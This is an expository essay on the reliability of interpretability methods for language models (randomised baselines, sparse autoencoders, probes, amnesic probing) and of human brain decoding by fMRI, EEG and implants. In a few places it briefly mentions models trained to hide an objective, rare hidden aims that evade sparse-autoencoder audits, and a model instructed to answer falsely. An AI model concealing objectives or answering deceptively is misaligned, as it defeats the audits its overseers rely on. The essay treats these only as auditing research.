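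$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the randomised networks that did at least as well as the real one. A small $\hat p$ means that the real network's score would be unusual for a random one. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, because if none of them matches the real network, $\hat p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

Comparing trained models with randomised ones changed the results of some standard experiments. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than on 100 randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the randomised versions only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia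 model's vectors for their names. The starting vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on it. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the randomised ones.

BERT's other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. The comparison separates what the trained layers contribute from what a probe could already find in the input, so a method that passes has found something that depends on training. But its explanation could be wrong, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes eliminating dead salmons as a low bar.

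### Explanations as statistical estimates

The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if she changed a particular unit. She also chooses which kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure their errors. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

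$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question $q$ comes up, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between them. If several explanations share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. She should also report how much the result varies with the data and with choices such as the random seed.

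A small example shows why the choice of interventions matters. Suppose that a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who only switches off units will find that either A or B alone is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so redundancy again leaves her with more than one smallest circuit. But if she sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if the network used only B. Setting B to 1 instead shows that the network does not use only A, so she learns that it uses both. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate circuits.

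The paper argues that many of the fixes made to methods so far, including random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to researchers who may prefer to fix each method as its faults appear, without adopting a general statistical framework. Its case for randomised controls is strong because they need few resources and have already changed results. The wider framework helps researchers to state their assumptions, but a researcher can still choose the questions that favour her preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this, and its only requirement is that she disclose the choice.

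### Sparse autoencoders on artificial data

Testing a method on a random network shows whether it finds something when it should find nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also tested whether sparse autoencoders recover directions known to be in the data. They generated artificial activations with 100 entries each by adding together an average of 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations and gave each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

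When every direction was equally common, three of the four autoencoders reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth autoencoder, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to be active for each example, recovered 99.9% of them. The data therefore contained enough information to identify almost all the directions.

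In a more realistic test, some directions were much more common than others. All four autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. The rarest directions appeared only about three times in a million examples, so more data might have helped. An auditor would still have reason to worry, because a hidden aim might also be active very rarely.

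Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where they did not know the right features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to them. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the restricted versions scored almost as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
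|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of interpretation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These tests evidently cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But one restricted version was not close to random, because it could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Its good scores are therefore weaker evidence against the tests than those of a version whose directions were fixed.

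### Concepts chosen in advance

Artificial activations may differ from those of a real model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used real models but controlled the text. They generated about 382,000 sentences from grammatical rules and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. They could also make two concepts occur together more often, for example by adding positive sentences about science. They then tested probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B and a very small Pythia model.

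Probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training sentences. This is unsurprising, since the probes were trained with labels for the concepts. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and detecting it as well as possible generally took about ten. A single feature for past tense, for example, would capture only part of what the autoencoder had learned about it.

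Most features responded to one concept, so changing a feature should mostly have affected that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that best matched a concept, set it to five times its highest normal value and measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. They divided the size of the intended effect by the total size of the effects on other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training sentences, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. A few features had ratios above 1. The side effects were spread over several concepts, so each could be much smaller than the intended effect.

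When the researchers changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The side effects therefore came from each feature separately, not from interference between them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check what each mechanism does to the model's output to establish that two mechanisms are independent, because showing that they don't interact is not enough.

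Mueller and colleagues may sometimes have changed the wrong feature. They cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues, which found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. The side effects may also reflect how the model works. Mueller and colleagues knew the sentiment and tense of every sentence, but not how the model represents them. If the model itself links science with positive sentiment, even a perfect method would find that changing one affects the other.

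Probes can also mix concepts without losing accuracy. Suppose that $T$ is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and that $N$ does the same for the food. A probe that outputs $T + N/2$ gives at least 1 to every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 to every review that criticises it, so it sorts the reviews perfectly even though its score also depends on the food. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found this problem in probes for service trained on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service. Most of this effect disappeared when the training reviews no longer linked the two opinions, but a researcher has to suspect that food might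 affect the score before making that change.

### Failed tests and limits in principle

Many of these failures were due to limitations of the methods. Engineers understood the microprocessor that the neuroscience methods failed to explain, and TopK autoencoders recovered directions that other autoencoders missed in the same data. A researcher who saw only the failures might have thought that the answers could not be found.

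Other failures are harder to interpret. If a method does not find the algorithm a designer had in mind, the method may be poor, or the evidence may not single out that algorithm. Establishing a limit in principle requires a proof that no method could do better, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Success on a known system is also limited evidence about an unknown one. TopK did well on data that Korznikov and colleagues built from sparse sums of directions, the structure that sparse autoencoders assume. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations have that structure throughout. Researchers can make the test more realistic by training a language model to hide an objective and asking others to find it. The researchers then know one thing the model has learned, but not everything it represents. They can tell whether a method missed the objective, but not what else it missed.

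## Decoding the human brain

Researchers who decode a human brain can check their answers only against what they showed a volunteer, what they asked her to imagine, and what she said or did. Every instrument safe to use on a living person also misses most of the brain's activity.

### What the instruments record

| Method | What it measures | Time scale | Spatial scale | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
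| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | About one image a second, with a delay of several seconds | About 2 mm | Brief events; differences between neighbouring neurons |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Deep activity; neurons that are not active in step |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | About a centimetre | Much the same as EEG |
| Implanted microelectrodes | Spikes near each electrode | Milliseconds | About a tenth of a millimetre | Nearly all the rest of the brain |

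A voxel 2 mm across in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains very roughly 200,000 neurons. If some become more active while others become less active, the blood signal may hardly change.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages produced by electrical currents in the brain, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same currents. The skull blurs voltages more than magnetic fields, which is one reason MEG often gives better results. In 2025, Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences from memory, and tried to decode each character from the recordings. On average, their decoder got 32% of the characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG.

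Even perfect EEG or MEG measurements would not determine what is happening inside the head. Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853 that different arrangements of currents inside a conductor can produce exactly the same voltages on its surface, and something similar is true of the magnetic fields outside it. Electrodes inside the brain avoid this limit.

Surgeons implant such electrodes only in people who may benefit from them. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who were severely paralysed or unable to speak clearly because of motor neurone disease or a stroke. Each had four or six arrays of 64 electrodes, mostly in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The researchers counted how often the voltage at each electrode crossed a threshold, in steps of 10 or 20 milliseconds, without trying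 to separate individual neurons. Even 384 electrodes sample a tiny part of a brain with about 86 billion neurons, so the results depend heavily on where the surgeon puts the electrodes. Arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand recorded little usable information about speech.

None of this comes close to the omniscient imaging that Aguirre imagined, so when a decoder fails, the instrument may be to blame.

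### Multivariate pattern analysis

Most decoding studies use multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), which examines many voxels or electrodes together. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain it with an experiment in which volunteers look at striped patches, called gratings, that tilt one way or the other. The researchers record the brain's response to each grating and choose a region to analyse, such as part of the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They then train a classifier to tell the responses to the two tilts apart.

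If the region had only two voxels, left-tilting gratings might produce average responses of 3 and 1, and right-tilting gratings 1 and 3. The mean is 2 in both cases, so researchers who averaged over the whole region, as most did before MVPA, would find no difference. A linear classifier can subtract the second response from the first and guess "left" if the result is positive. With more voxels, it computes a longer weighted sum, using weights learned in training.

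An analysis may include 10,000 to 50,000 voxels, according to Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*. That is usually far more than the number of responses, so a classifier has enough adjustable weights to fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. To guard against this, researchers test the classifier on data not used to train it. They repeat the training and testing until every part of the data has served as the test set, then check whether the average accuracy is better than chance.

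Researchers using MVPA soon found information that averaging had missed. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues detected information about faces in the underside of the brain even after excluding the small area then thought to specialise in faces. In 2005, Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on brain responses to single gratings, then showed volunteers two gratings on top of each other and asked them to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended grating nearly 80% of the time. The picture was the same whichever grating the volunteer attended to, so this information could not have come from the picture alone.

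### The strength of a reverse inference

Aguirre objected to reverse inference because something else might have activated the region, but the activity could still make a particular mental process more likely. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) calculated how much more likely activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, makes such a process.

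He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A 20 mm cube in Broca's area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language, or 19.1%, and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not, or 8.5%. Let $L$ mean that a task involves language and $A$ that the region is active. If a researcher thinks beforehand that the chance of $L$ is 50%, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

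The activity raises the odds by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. A researcher who started with a probability of 10% would end up at about 20%.

Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. The factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm across and 1.7 for one 40 mm across, and what people call Broca's area is closer in volume to a 28 mm cube. The database's labels were also very broad. A researcher who sees activity in Broca's area usually wants to know whether the subject is using, say, grammar or verbal memory, but the label "language" covers both. Poldrack points out that inferences from behaviour have the same problem, since a slow answer can also have many causes.

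Weiskopf distinguishes two goals a researcher might have in making a reverse inference. One is to predict from brain activity whether a mental process is occurring. Any reliable sign is enough for this, just as a doctor can diagnose diabetes from a blood protein that does not cause it. The other is to show that the activity carries out the process, which requires evidence about what the activity causes. If one region carries out a process and always triggers activity in a second region, researchers can predict the process equally well from either region, even though only the first carries it out.

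### Language, scenes and inner speech

In 2023, Tang and colleagues in Texas decoded continuous language from fMRI. Three volunteers each listened to about 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner, and the researchers trained a model to predict each person's brain activity from the words. To decode a new story, they had a language model propose continuations and kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan. Over 90% of the decoded words were wrong by the usual measure, but the output often preserved the meaning. When one volunteer heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. It also recovered some of the gist of silent films and of stories that volunteers imagined telling.

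In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated descriptions of videos from people's brain activity. Horikawa scanned six people for about 17 hours each while they watched or recalled short silent clips. Online workers had written 20 captions for each clip, and a language model converted the captions into lists of numbers representing their meaning. For each person, Horikawa trained linear decoders on about 2,100 clips to predict these numbers from brain activity. To describe a new clip, the program started from a meaningless placeholder and revised it 100 times. Each time, a second language model suggested words to add or replace, and the program kept the versions whose numbers best matched those decoded from the brain.

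With data averaged over five viewings, the descriptions identified the correct clip out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The volunteers later read a short prompt and recalled a clip with their eyes closed. For the volunteers with the best results, the descriptions identified the recalled clip nearly 40% of the time, even though the decoders were trained only on data from watching clips. A description can identify the right clip even if much of it is wrong. If only one of the 100 clips shows a dog, the word "dog" may be enough.

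The sentences' structure could have come from the language models, so Horikawa tested whether word order mattered. Shuffling the words of a description made it match the decoded numbers less well, and decoders trained on shuffled captions led to incoherent text. The structure therefore seems to come partly from the brain data. Accuracy was almost the same after he removed the regions that specialise in language. But the clips came from the web and mostly showed ordinary events, so it is unclear whether the method would correctly describe an unusual one, such as a man biting a dog. The recall results are also harder to interpret because the blood signal from reading a prompt might last into the recall period. However, descriptions from the reading period were less accurate, which suggests that recalling the clip contributed most of the signal.

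Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech, the experience of saying words silently to oneself. People who use speech implants normally have to try to speak, which can be tiring. Three of the participants instead imagined saying sentences shown on a screen. A neural network turned the recordings into speech sounds and a language model turned the sounds into words, all in real time. Training used earlier recordings of attempted speech and up to an hour of inner speech. The word error rate was 14–33%, depending on the participant, with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26–54% for the two participants who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary.

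In most of the arrays that responded to inner speech, silent words produced patterns much like those for the same words in attempted speech, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode inner speech better than chance. This raises a privacy concern, so the researchers looked for ways to prevent it. They found that average activity differed between attempted and imagined speech, and they successfully trained a decoder to ignore inner speech. They also tested a version that stayed locked until the user silently said a keyword, and it correctly identified whether the keyword had been said 98.75% of the time.

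Kunz and colleagues also tried to decode thoughts that they had not asked participants to put into words. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid, without being told how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. The language model, which was limited to numbers, could not have produced this order because it treated each number independently of the others. But when participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish this output because they could not tell whether it reflected what the participants had thought.

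### Grading the results

Rathkopf and colleagues define mind reading as working out what someone is thinking by feeding only brain data into a predictive program, without the person deliberately producing words or other conventional symbols during the test. By this definition, using a classifier to tell whether someone is looking at a face or a house counts as mind reading, so researchers have been doing it since about 2001. The definition seems to exclude Kunz and colleagues' real-time device, because its users chose to produce words silently. The counting experiment is closer to meeting it, since nobody asked the participants to say anything.

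Because the definition is so easy to satisfy, Rathkopf and colleagues also propose four dimensions on which one mind-reading experiment can be better than another. Granularity is how finely a decoder distinguishes between thoughts. Generalization is how far its tests differ from its training, for example by using new people or unfamiliar scenes. Independence from the stimulus is high when the thought does not depend on what the experimenter presents. Independence from background knowledge is high when the answer comes from the brain data and not from facts built into the program. The recent results do unevenly on them:

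| Dimension | Tang and colleagues | Horikawa | Kunz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | The gist of a passage, with few exact words | A sentence for each clip | Individual words from a vocabulary of up to 125,000 |
| Generalization | New stories, imagined stories and silent films | New clips, and from watching to recalling | New sentences, and partly from attempted to inner speech |
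| Independence from the stimulus | Low for stories heard, higher for imagined ones | Low for clips watched, moderate for clips recalled on request | Moderate for sentences on a screen, higher for counting |
| Independence from background knowledge | Low: a language model proposes the words | Low to moderate: a language model suggests words, but other tests support the structure | Low for sentences, higher for counting |

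All three groups trained their decoders on each participant separately. In 2023, Tang and colleagues found that decoders trained on other people's data did little better than chance. But in 2025, Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to new people with about an hour of scanning each, so the need for many hours of data from every person is probably a practical limit.

The less a thought depends on the stimulus, the harder it is to check whether a decoder has identified it correctly. If a volunteer's mind wanders to an obscure painter, the experimenter has no record of the thought unless she reports it, and then the experimenter could have learned it without the scanner. Some experiments avoid this problem. Rissman and colleagues had volunteers wear cameras that took pictures automatically for three weeks. Weeks later, the volunteers lay in a scanner and looked at pictures from their own cameras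 and from other people's. A decoder could tell almost perfectly which pictures came from a volunteer's own life, and the researchers could check its answers because they knew whose camera had taken each picture.

Rathkopf and colleagues also argue that no technology will ever be able to decode every possible thought accurately. Someone looking at a chair can think that it is a chair, a Barcelona chair, or a Barcelona chair designed by Mies van der Rohe in 1929, and can keep adding detail. However finely an experiment distinguishes between thoughts, a person can have a more complex one. This is a good argument against any decoder that chooses from a fixed list of labels, but it is weaker against one that builds sentences, which could in principle describe thoughts that its designers never listed. The argument also shows that no finite set of tests could confirm that such a decoder worked for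 every thought, but that is separate from whether it could work.

### Where the accuracy comes from

In 2022, Jabakhanji, Vigotsky and colleagues used decoders for mental states such as pain to test the common view that MVPA works because the brain stores information in fine-grained patterns, which the classifier learns to recognise. Blurring the patterns, so that each voxel took on an average of its surroundings, did not reduce accuracy, and neither did discarding a random 90% of the voxels. Simple maps of average activity did about as well as the trained decoders.

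This shows that the decoders did not need fine-grained codes, so their success is not evidence for them. The brain may still have such codes, since it could store the same information in many places. The researchers also found that a decoder could be good at telling two states apart but poor at identifying one by itself. A doctor who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is in pain needs a decoder that can identify pain by itself. *Mental state decoders*, a 2024 opinion article, goes further and argues that fMRI decoders cannot separate the brain's mechanisms from their by-products, and probably cannot support real-world decisions either. The argument does not extend to implants like those of Kunz and colleagues, which can help someone communicate whether or not anyone understands why they work.

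Pictures reconstructed from brain activity can also look more accurate than they are. Many of the most striking ones come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at thousands of photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. A decoder estimates features of the picture a person saw, and an image generator turns those features into a realistic photograph. In 2024, Shirakawa, Kamitani and colleagues found that leading methods did much worse on a different dataset, whose test pictures were less like its training pictures. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fell into about 40 groups with similar content, and the test photographs resembled those used for training. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent success came from recognising a familiar category and letting the generator supply a convincing example. For instance, a decoder could detect that someone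 is looking at a giraffe, and the generator could then produce a realistic picture of a different giraffe.

### The decoder's dictum

Researchers who decode something from a brain region often conclude that the region represents it. This inference relies on what Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum, the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence about what a pattern of activity represents. They find the dictum in papers by several developers of MVPA and argue that it is false.

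The dictum rests on the usual argument for linear decoders, that later neurons should be able to extract any information that a weighted sum can. Researchers who accept this argument usually agree that decoding the information with a nonlinear classifier would not justify the same conclusion.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also greedy. They will use any difference between the conditions, whatever its source, and researchers rarely know which difference that is. For example, classifiers can decode the orientation of a grating from V1, which contains columns of neurons that respond to particular orientations. But voxels are generally too coarse to pick out the columns directly. The classifier may instead use small imbalances in how many columns of each kind a voxel contains, large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the grating.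 So although V1 does represent orientation, the classifier may not be decoding it from the same signals the brain uses.

The mismatch between decoding accuracy and what neurons respond to is clearer for motion. Most neurons in area V5 (also called MT+) respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded direction with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. A later study traced the difference to a response bias found in V1 and its neighbours but not in V5. Ranking regions by how well motion can be decoded from them would therefore put V5 below V1, even though V5 is more specialised for motion.

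MVPA can also fail to decode information that the brain represents. Dubois and colleagues used both fMRI and electrodes to record from areas of the macaque brain that specialise in faces. In some of these areas, the responses of individual neurons clearly varied from face to face, but MVPA could not decode the face's identity from the scans. The neurons that responded to a given face were probably too scattered for the response of whole voxels to vary too.

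One could defend the dictum by requiring that the decoding also predict behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked volunteers to distinguish shapes, and could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and a later area that processes objects. Decoding from the later area worked only when the volunteer answered correctly, which suggests that the volunteers relied on information there. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, because a region's activity can vary with the information that guides behaviour even if the rest of the brain never uses that activity.

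They propose fixing this by using a psychological model to connect the structure of the activity with the structure of behaviour. For example, if volunteers judge that a dog is more like a cat than like a hammer, a region that guides those judgements might respond to the dog more as it does to the cat than as it does to the hammer. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested a related prediction about speed. They trained a classifier to separate brain responses to two categories of object and measured how far each response lay from the boundary between the categories. Volunteers took longer to categorise objects whose responses lay near the boundary, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts for borderline cases.

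This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it tests whether people's behaviour reflects the format of the information. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that it settles what a region represents. Without an intervention, it also can't rule out a second region that has the same structure but that the brain never uses.

Weiskopf raises three related objections to treating MVPA as a solution to the problem of reverse inference. One is that a classifier's weights don't reliably show where the information is, though researchers often plot them on a picture of the brain as if they did. If one voxel's response is $x_1 = s + 2d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise, and another's is only the noise, $x_2 = d$, a good classifier will compute $x_1 - 2x_2 = s$. The voxel that carries no signal then gets a weight twice as large in magnitude as the one that does.

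Another objection is that the weights can be unstable. In one study, settings that gave about 72% accuracy produced maps that had nothing in common from one training run to the next. Accuracy fell as the maps became more repeatable, and was down to 50% by the time the correlation between maps reached 0.5. The last objection, which Weiskopf also makes in *What Decoding Can't Do*, is that classifiers do not identify causes. A classifier works equally well whether the brain activity causes what the classifier predicts or results from it.

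Decoding may provide some evidence about representation. Poldrack's approach suggests that the strength of this evidence depends on how often researchers can decode information from places that do not use it. Weiskopf cites a study that decoded information about reinforcement, such as whether a choice was rewarded, from 30% of voxels, in almost every major part of the brain. If few of those voxels use the information, successful decoding can raise the odds that a particular voxel does by a factor of about three at most. That increase is useful for deciding where to intervene.

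### Memories without visible activity

A decoder can also fail because there is no activity to record. Neuroscientists traditionally assumed that when someone holds a phone number in mind for a few seconds, some neurons keep firing until the person uses it. In 2008, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed that the connections between neurons could hold the memory while the neurons are quiet. A burst of spikes leaves extra calcium at the ends of the active neurons, which strengthens their connections for a second or so, and an occasional burst would refresh the memory. Researchers call a memory stored this way activity-silent.

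Rose and colleagues tested the idea in 2016. They asked volunteers to remember two items, then told them which one they would be asked about first. A classifier could still detect that item in the EEG, but evidence of the other item fell to the level expected for something the volunteer was not remembering. The researchers then briefly stimulated part of the brain with a magnetic pulse to the head. The classifier could detect the other item again for a moment, but only while the volunteer might still be asked about it.

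Wolff and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 by flashing a bright, meaningless pattern on a screen. They compared the flash to a sonar ping, whose echo reveals a silent object. The brain's response to the flash depended on what volunteers were remembering, including items they were not attending to. After the researchers told them they could forget an item, the response no longer depended on it.

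These experiments show that a stimulus can make a memory decodable, but EEG misses too much neural activity to show that the memory was silent beforehand. Schneegans and Bays simulated a memory system whose neurons never stopped firing, and it reproduced other results that researchers had taken as evidence of silent storage. In 2018, Christophel and colleagues used fMRI to decode unattended items from parts of the parietal and frontal cortex, but not from early visual areas.

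Barbosa and colleagues made the most direct challenge in 2021, when they reanalysed the EEG recordings from the flash experiments. They found that the earlier failure to decode unattended items was due to weak statistics. With more data, or by measuring the strength of brain waves at around ten cycles a second, they could decode those items before the flash. The flash may therefore have made existing activity easier to detect. They did not reanalyse the magnetic pulse experiment, so their work doesn't show whether the same explanation applies there.

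Electrodes in monkeys avoid some of EEG's weaknesses, but they have not ended the dispute. Some researchers report neurons that fire throughout the delay. Others find short bursts separated by quiet gaps, and argue that averaging many trials makes the bursts look continuous. Both could be right about different neurons or tasks.

If some memories survive for a while only in the connections, they are short-lived dispositional states. Even a perfect recording of every spike during the gap would miss them unless it also included the strength of every connection. Without those strengths, an experimenter could still reactivate the memory if she found a stimulus that worked and applied it before the trace faded.

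## Trained probes in language models

The decoder's dictum, that successful decoding is strong evidence of representation, is no more reliable for probes in language models than for brain decoders. But it is much easier to test in language models, because researchers can change a model's activations and rerun the model.

### One probe from start to finish

The probes that Klein trained on restaurant reviews show the usual procedure. Klein ran labelled reviews through a language model, took the residual stream at one layer and averaged it over the tokens, which gave one vector $h$ for each review. Klein then rescaled each entry to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training reviews. Calling the result $z(h)$, a linear probe gives the review the score

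$$s(h) = w^\top z(h) + b = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(h) + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight per entry and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, turns the score into a probability,

$$P(\text{praises the service} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(h)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the vector had only two entries, with weights 2 and −1 and $b = -0.5$. A review with $z = (1.5,\ 0.5)$ would score $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, so the probe would give an 88% probability that it praises the service.

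Klein chose the layer and the penalty using reviews kept out of training, then tested the probes on another set of reviews. The test measured how often a probe scored a review praising the service higher than one criticising it. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.97.

This result means that a weighted sum of one layer's entries separates the two groups of reviews. The probe has no output for anything else. If the model also represented a review as sarcastic, a researcher would have to think of testing for sarcasm, collect labelled examples and train another probe to find out.

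A probe may also learn something unintended from its labels. Klein trained 70 linear readouts to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using examples in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On Qwen, 65 of the 70 were statistically as accurate as the best one. But changing only the names, pronouns and other gendered words moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores.

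A probe can also pick up associations from its own training data. Words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words appeared more often in negative ones, the probes became sensitive to the words as well as to the opinions. Klein reduced the problem, with little loss of accuracy, by choosing probes that still worked when the correlation was reversed.

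### How much a probe learns by itself

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. To predict parts of speech, for example, it could learn to recognise each word and look up the word's usual category. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always have label 7. No language model has learned these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

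$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, suggested instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot needs more bits.

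Control tasks can be misleading too. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, contrary to an assumption in Hewitt and Liang's argument. The control task gives every occurrence of "dog" the same random label, and the activations carry information about which word it is, so a probe that is good at extracting that information will do well on the task.

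The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the labels were shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

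### Removing a property and watching behaviour

A selective probe can still find information that the model never uses. To test for use, a researcher can remove what the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The simplest method subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{w^\top w}\, w$$

In the two-entry example, $(1.5,\ 0.5)$ becomes $(0.5,\ 1)$, which scores −0.5. Every other activation would also score −0.5, so this probe could no longer separate any reviews.

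Elazar and colleagues developed this approach, called amnesic probing, in 2021. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the steps for a property such as syntax. The researcher checks that syntax is decodable, removes it, and measures whether the model gets worse at predicting words. She then checks that removing the same number of random directions does less harm, and that putting the syntax information back restores performance. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe decodes a property does not necessarily show how much the model depends on it.

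Removing too much may damage unrelated abilities, and removing too little may leave a second copy of the property for the model to use. If a third entry in the example also tracked opinions of the service, the model could rely on that entry and behave as before. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore rejects removing a single direction as a test of whether a model needs a property. Its title suggests training a new probe after the removal to check whether the property can still be detected.

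Researchers can also change a property without deleting it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that altered how BERT encoded the boundaries of relative clauses. BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs then changed in the way one would expect from English grammar. This is much better evidence than decoding alone that BERT represents clause boundaries, because the change affected verb choice, which depends on those boundaries.

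### Information that the model does not use

Some probes find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had to choose between about 50 candidate answers. On the trials it got wrong, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The final layer therefore still contained information about the correct answer that the model's final choice did not reflect. The result does not show where processing went wrong, because the output scores may also have identified the correct answer, as they did in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment with six tasks.

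Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly with "True" or "False". Earlier work had shown that changing activations along the probe's direction affected such answers. Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice responded to small changes in them. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common.

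Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the features were chosen on half the statements and tested on the rest. The direction as a whole affects the model's answers, but how closely a feature aligns with it poorly predicts whether that feature carries the effect. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so it did not make the model honest.

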